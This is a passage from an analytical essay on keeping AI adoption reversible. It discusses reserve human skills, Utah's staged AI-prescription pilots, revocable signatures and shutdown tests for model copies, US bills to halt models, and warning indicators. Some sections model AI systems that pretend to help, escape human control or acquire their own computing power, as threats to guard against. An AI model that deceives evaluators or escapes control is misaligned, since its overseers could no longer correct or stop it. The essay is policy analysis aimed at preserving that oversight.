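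Liebowitz and Margolis later distinguished three cases that people tend to confuse. History can matter without making anyone worse off, as when two standards are equally good. People can also regret a choice even though nobody could have known better at the time. In the third case, which they count as a market failure, people could have known better and could have done better for less than the cost of switching. They think convincing examples of this are rare. Defenders of path dependence reply that this test is too strict, since people often stay stuck because organising a switch costs so much.

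Railways show how much coordination can do. Jedlička notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War. After the war, most lines in the South still used a wider gauge than those in the North. In 1886, after months of preparation, workers moved one rail on some 11,500 miles of southern track in about two days. Each railway had an obvious reason to take part, because its trains could then run on the others' lines.

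Switching from one AI supplier to another is often easier than moving a railway track, since a person can type the same request into a rival's system. But Jedlička suggests that early decisions about training data and about what a model refuses to do could influence the systems that succeed it. People could also depend more on AI each year until they cannot do without it, even if many suppliers compete and customers can leave a bad one.

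Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is also weaker for public forums and junior jobs. It relies on someone being able to collect money from those who would gain by a switch. A company with a better AI system can do that, because its customers benefit. Someone who wants to bring back the forums or jobs would have to collect from future readers who don't yet know what they are missing, and from young people who haven't earned anything yet.

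## What would keep AI-driven change reversible

Bringing back a forum or a junior post is hard to do at a profit, so someone would have to keep such things going deliberately. This is counteractive niche construction, as when bees cool a hot nest with water. A remedy can act on any of the four obstacles to recovery: the changed surroundings may persist, the people in them may have changed, feedback may hold the new state in place, or those who gain from it may defend it. No single remedy deals with all four, and most take resources every year, even if no one ever needs them.

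### People who can still do the work

In 2006 nearly all Dutch voters used voting machines. That October, campaigners showed on television that someone left alone with the most common model for a few minutes could replace its chips and falsify the results. By 2008 the government had gone back to paper ballots. This was fairly easy because anyone can mark a ballot, and volunteers can learn to count them in an evening. When the US Naval Academy went back to teaching celestial navigation, another academy still taught it. These cases suggest that people can return to an older practice when the skills are simple or someone has kept them alive. They give much less reason to think a country could revive surgery after a generation without surgeons.

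Regular practice without AI addresses the second obstacle by limiting how much people's skills change. A hospital could have its doctors read one scan in ten unaided. If an unaided reading takes twice as long, reading all the scans would take 10% longer. But once AI is clearly better than doctors at reading scans, the patients whose scans are read unaided would get worse care, so it would be better for doctors to practise on old scans whose diagnoses later tests confirmed. Employers have little reason to pay for this practice, so licensing bodies would probably have to require it, as aviation regulators require pilots to practise emergencies in simulators. Even then, it could become a formality, with easy cases and no consequences for failing.

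Practice can't replace experts who retire, so a profession also has to train new ones. Suppose it has 3,000 experts who each work for 30 years, and society wants to keep 600 who can work and teach without AI. Twenty people then have to qualify each year, and if training takes five years, there will be 100 trainees at any time. If each trainee costs $60,000 a year more than their work is worth, the total is $6 million a year, or $2,000 for each of today's experts. That seems affordable, and a levy on the whole profession would stop firms from free-riding. Public money could also pay for it. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, already pays hospitals part of the cost of training new doctors. The scheme would fail if trainees left because they saw no career in the work.

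Archives address the first obstacle by keeping a copy of the old surroundings. They are cheap enough that libraries, hospitals and AI developers could all keep them. The most useful ones would hold what a learner needs, such as scans without AI markings. But as people add to an archive, its keepers need to know which additions AI didn't make. Utah passed a law in 2026 that requires a kind of digital fingerprint for photos and videos, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The fingerprint lets viewers tell whether a picture came from a real camera. Typed text is much harder to mark this way.

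### Loosening control by stages

Utah is also testing a way to hand over work gradually. In October 2026 it approved an AI system from the company Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne, at prices starting from $4.99 a month, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can prescribe only certain treatments that adults put on their skin, and it can't treat severe cases. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

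1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a person.

To advance to the next stage, the system must agree with doctors 95% of the time, cause no serious adverse events, and receive written approval from the state. Published accounts differ on how often doctors check the system. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

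These tests would catch a bad system but can't rule out rare harm. If doctors really agreed with the system only 90% of the time, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% over 100 patients. And if none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 170. That may be good enough for acne cream, which seldom does serious harm. The Utah office says it is less willing to test uses where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

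The rules do allow the change to be reversed. After a severe adverse event or a critical failure, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. The state can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, which restores the old rule. Otherwise, this pilot expires on 5 October 2027, and Utah law allows at most two one-year extensions. An expiry date helps with the fourth obstacle because the company has to ask for a renewal, whereas opponents of a permanent rule would have to ask for its repeal.

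Whether the change can be reversed in practice depends on how many doctors are available. Suppose the service grew to 50,000 prescriptions a month and each review took three minutes. Checking a tenth of them would take 250 hours, or less than two full-time doctors. Having two doctors review each prescription would take 5,000 hours, or more than thirty full-time doctors. A company that employed only two would have to stop prescribing until it found the rest. For acne, stopping is fine as long as dermatologists have time to see the patients. But the stages don't ensure that dermatologists stay in business, and a doctor who only approves an AI system's choices may get worse at choosing. Loosening oversight in stages is a good way to find problems early, but without a reserve of doctors it doesn't guarantee that the change can be reversed.

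Another Utah pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has already led to a dispute over whether to stop it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal. However, the state has tightened the conditions by removing two drugs from the pilot's list and requiring the system to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. Previously, 250 in total was enough.

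About three months into that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Regulators may therefore have to loosen control before they can learn whether doing so is worthwhile. Neither pilot seems to have tested returning from a later stage to full review.

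### Control over copies

A company can withdraw an AI system only while it controls the copies. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration to justify regulating before developers lose that control. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They compare the situation to the period before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how new diseases could reach people and stricter rules could have made this less likely. The argument is strong for cheap measures but weaker for expensive ones, because the principle covers only cost-effective measures.

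Rana and Singh propose that developers keep records of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memories and modifications. Developers would be barred from releasing a system that buys its own cloud computing or deploys itself without supervision. Every variant would carry a revocable digital signature, and developers would check that it still shut down properly in unfamiliar conditions. These measures address the first obstacle by making it possible to remove the constructor. Developers would pay for the records and tests, but cloud companies would also have to take part, because revoking a signature stops a copy only on computers that check signatures. A stolen or openly released model could still run elsewhere.

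Regulators could also penalise AI systems that don't help people by limiting how widely developers can deploy them. Lo and Zhao find that such penalties can be too strong as well as too weak. In one of their examples, helping people costs an AI system 10% of its growth, pretending to help costs 15%, and escaping human control costs 20%. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten. The table shows how fast each kind of system grows, where 1 is the growth of a self-serving system that nobody penalises:

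| Penalty | Serves itself | Helps people | Pretends to help | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A system still gains most by serving itself when the penalty is 10%. At 90%, helpful systems lose so much through evaluators' mistakes that a system gains more by pretending to help. Really helping is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. But if evaluators misjudged one system in twenty, the same formulas would give no upper limit, and any penalty above about 11% would work. In this example, better evaluation does more good than harsher punishment.

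Lo and Zhao also argue that people should set up lasting incentives for helpful behaviour before AI can reproduce without human permission. In their simulations, the share of helpful behaviour stayed at 87% or more on average during the first 50 AI generations after control ended, but selection was slowly reducing it to between 20% and 48%. People watching the first few years might easily conclude that it had been safe to give up control.

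Acting later is much harder because helpful systems have to recover from small numbers. If self-serving systems outnumber them 1,000 to 1, and new incentives make the helpful systems grow 1% faster per generation, they need about 690 generations to match the self-serving systems' numbers. At three months to a year per generation, that is well over a century. Selection also can't bring back a kind of system that has disappeared, which is a reason to keep copies of old models. Developers could speed up the recovery by retraining systems, but only if they still controlled them.

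### Ownership, votes and legal rights

Other remedies are meant to keep institutions dependent on people, or at least answerable to them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenues progressively. Governments would give some of the tax money to people and use some to subsidise human participation in important sectors. This would address the third obstacle by weakening the feedback between AI profits and political influence.

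Subsidies like these get more expensive as AI improves. If a person does a job for $60,000 a year and AI does it for $40,000, a subsidy of $20,000 keeps the person competitive. If the cost of AI falls to $4,000, the subsidy has to rise to $56,000. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about limits on AI in general: the more value is lost by following a rule, the more reason companies have to get around it. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

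Giving people a share of the capital would reduce output less, but it matters who controls the payments. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. A government would find it harder to take shares people owned in their own names. But people short of money might sell theirs cheaply, as many Russians did with the privatisation vouchers of the early 1990s.

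Votes and legal rights are much easier to keep than to win back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand without AI, and AI delegates that faithfully argue for the people they represent. They doubt that direct democracy would be enough, because it would leave the state more exposed to any changes AI had made to the culture. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

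A right to a human decision is a more modest measure. European Union law already gives people this right for some fully automated decisions, and patients in Utah's pilots can ask for a doctor without giving a reason. Such a right requires institutions to keep a few people who can make these decisions. It fails if those people just confirm what the AI recommended, which regulators could check by counting how often they change the result.

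People also need to be able to leave a service. Another Utah law, passed in 2026, sets a standard so that social media users can take their data to a competitor. A similar rule for AI systems would make it easier to switch suppliers, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to manage without AI.

### What the American bills would let the government stop

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on the most advanced AI. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version of FRONTIER would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American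 Innovation, a think tank.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model does unintended harm to others. The government could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change an AI system in days, while organisations take months to change and laws can take years.

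None of the bills is law. In September, a senator announced a separate bill for an AI "kill switch", but Congress had no timetable for voting on it (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). The strength of a power to block releases also depends on the agency that uses it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that under a similar proposal, the testing agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release.

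A model is easiest to block before release, because nobody depends on it yet. Halting one that hospitals and tax offices have used for years is much harder. Officials might decide that switching it off would do more damage than leaving it on, and companies would know this. Switching it off also wouldn't retrain anyone or bring workers back to a profession. So the power to stop AI depends partly on whether enough people can still work without it.

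Lo and Zhao include this link in their model. In one example, helping people reduces an AI system's growth by 20%. The penalty people can impose for not helping is proportional to the share of them who can manage without AI, and reaches 50% if everyone can. Helping is therefore worthwhile for the system only if more than 40% of people keep that ability, far more than the tenth that natural selection favoured in the earlier example.

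### When rivals keep nobody

A firm that pays for staff it rarely needs may lose out to a competitor that doesn't. Suppose these reserve staff cost a firm 3% of its revenue each year, and a long AI failure would cost a firm without them 40% of a year's revenue. The reserve pays for itself if failures happen more often than about once in 13 years. If each failure also does equal harm to customers and neighbours, the reserve benefits society as long as failures happen more often than about once in 27 years. At one failure every 20 years, keeping the reserve would therefore benefit society but lose the firm money.

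Governments require every bank to hold capital against losses, so no bank can gain an advantage by holding less. Requiring every hospital or accounting firm to keep some people who can work without AI would likewise stop competitors from gaining an advantage by dismissing theirs, but the rule would not apply to rivals abroad. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. Avoiding that would take an international agreement and some way for each country to check that the others were complying.

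But competition can also favour keeping human skills. An army or bank that can't work without AI, like a navy that can't navigate without GPS, has a weakness its rivals can attack, so it has its own reasons to keep people in practice. Competition is a bigger threat to things that mostly benefit outsiders, such as training posts and public forums, and to expensive rules, such as having a person approve every trade. Archives and yearly drills are sensible places to start because they cost too little to decide which firm survives.

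### Indicators and warning levels

These measures help only if someone notices the problem while people can still go back. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. Both rates are needed because a 6% disagreement rate with the AI isn't alarming if doctors disagree among themselves 8% of the time.

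For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's. They would also track how much AI systems spend without supervision, how many major corporate decisions they mostly make, and how complicated new laws are. These indicators would show whether people were losing influence. To find out whether people could get it back, one would have to test what they can still do. The following indicators and levels are proposals that nobody has tested:

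| Proposed indicator | Proposed warning level | Proposed alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in a yearly test without AI, compared with scores before AI | Below 90% | Below 75% |
| People qualifying to work without AI, per expert who retires | Below 0.5 for three years | Below 0.2 |
| Share of AI decisions that available staff could review if full review resumed | Below 50% | Below 20% |
| Time needed in a drill to restore an essential service without AI | More than half as long as users can wait | Longer than users can wait |
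| Share of an AI system's copies that its developer can stop within a day | Below 100% | Below 100%, with some copies obtaining their own computing power |

The right numbers would differ between a hospital and an accounting firm. At the warning level, an organisation would stop handing more work to AI until the figure recovered. At the alarm level, it would return to an earlier stage of human review, or start emergency training if it no longer had the staff to do so. Regulators would have to set these responses in advance, as Utah does by keeping a pilot at its current stage if it misses a benchmark. Otherwise, anyone who gained from the change could argue each time that the level was too strict.

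Slower recovery from small disturbances might be another warning sign. In the lake equation, a little extra phosphorus takes nearly three times as long to fade when the inflow is 0.65, just short of the tipping point, as when it is 0.4. An accounting firm might use AI more than usual in tax season. If it once returned to its normal way of working within a month and now takes three, feedback may be getting stronger. The firm may also have found that AI has improved, and a drill without AI would help distinguish the two explanations. But slower recovery can't give warning of a shock large enough to push the system past the tipping point at once, such as a price cut that leads most firms to dismiss their last staff who work without AI in the same year.
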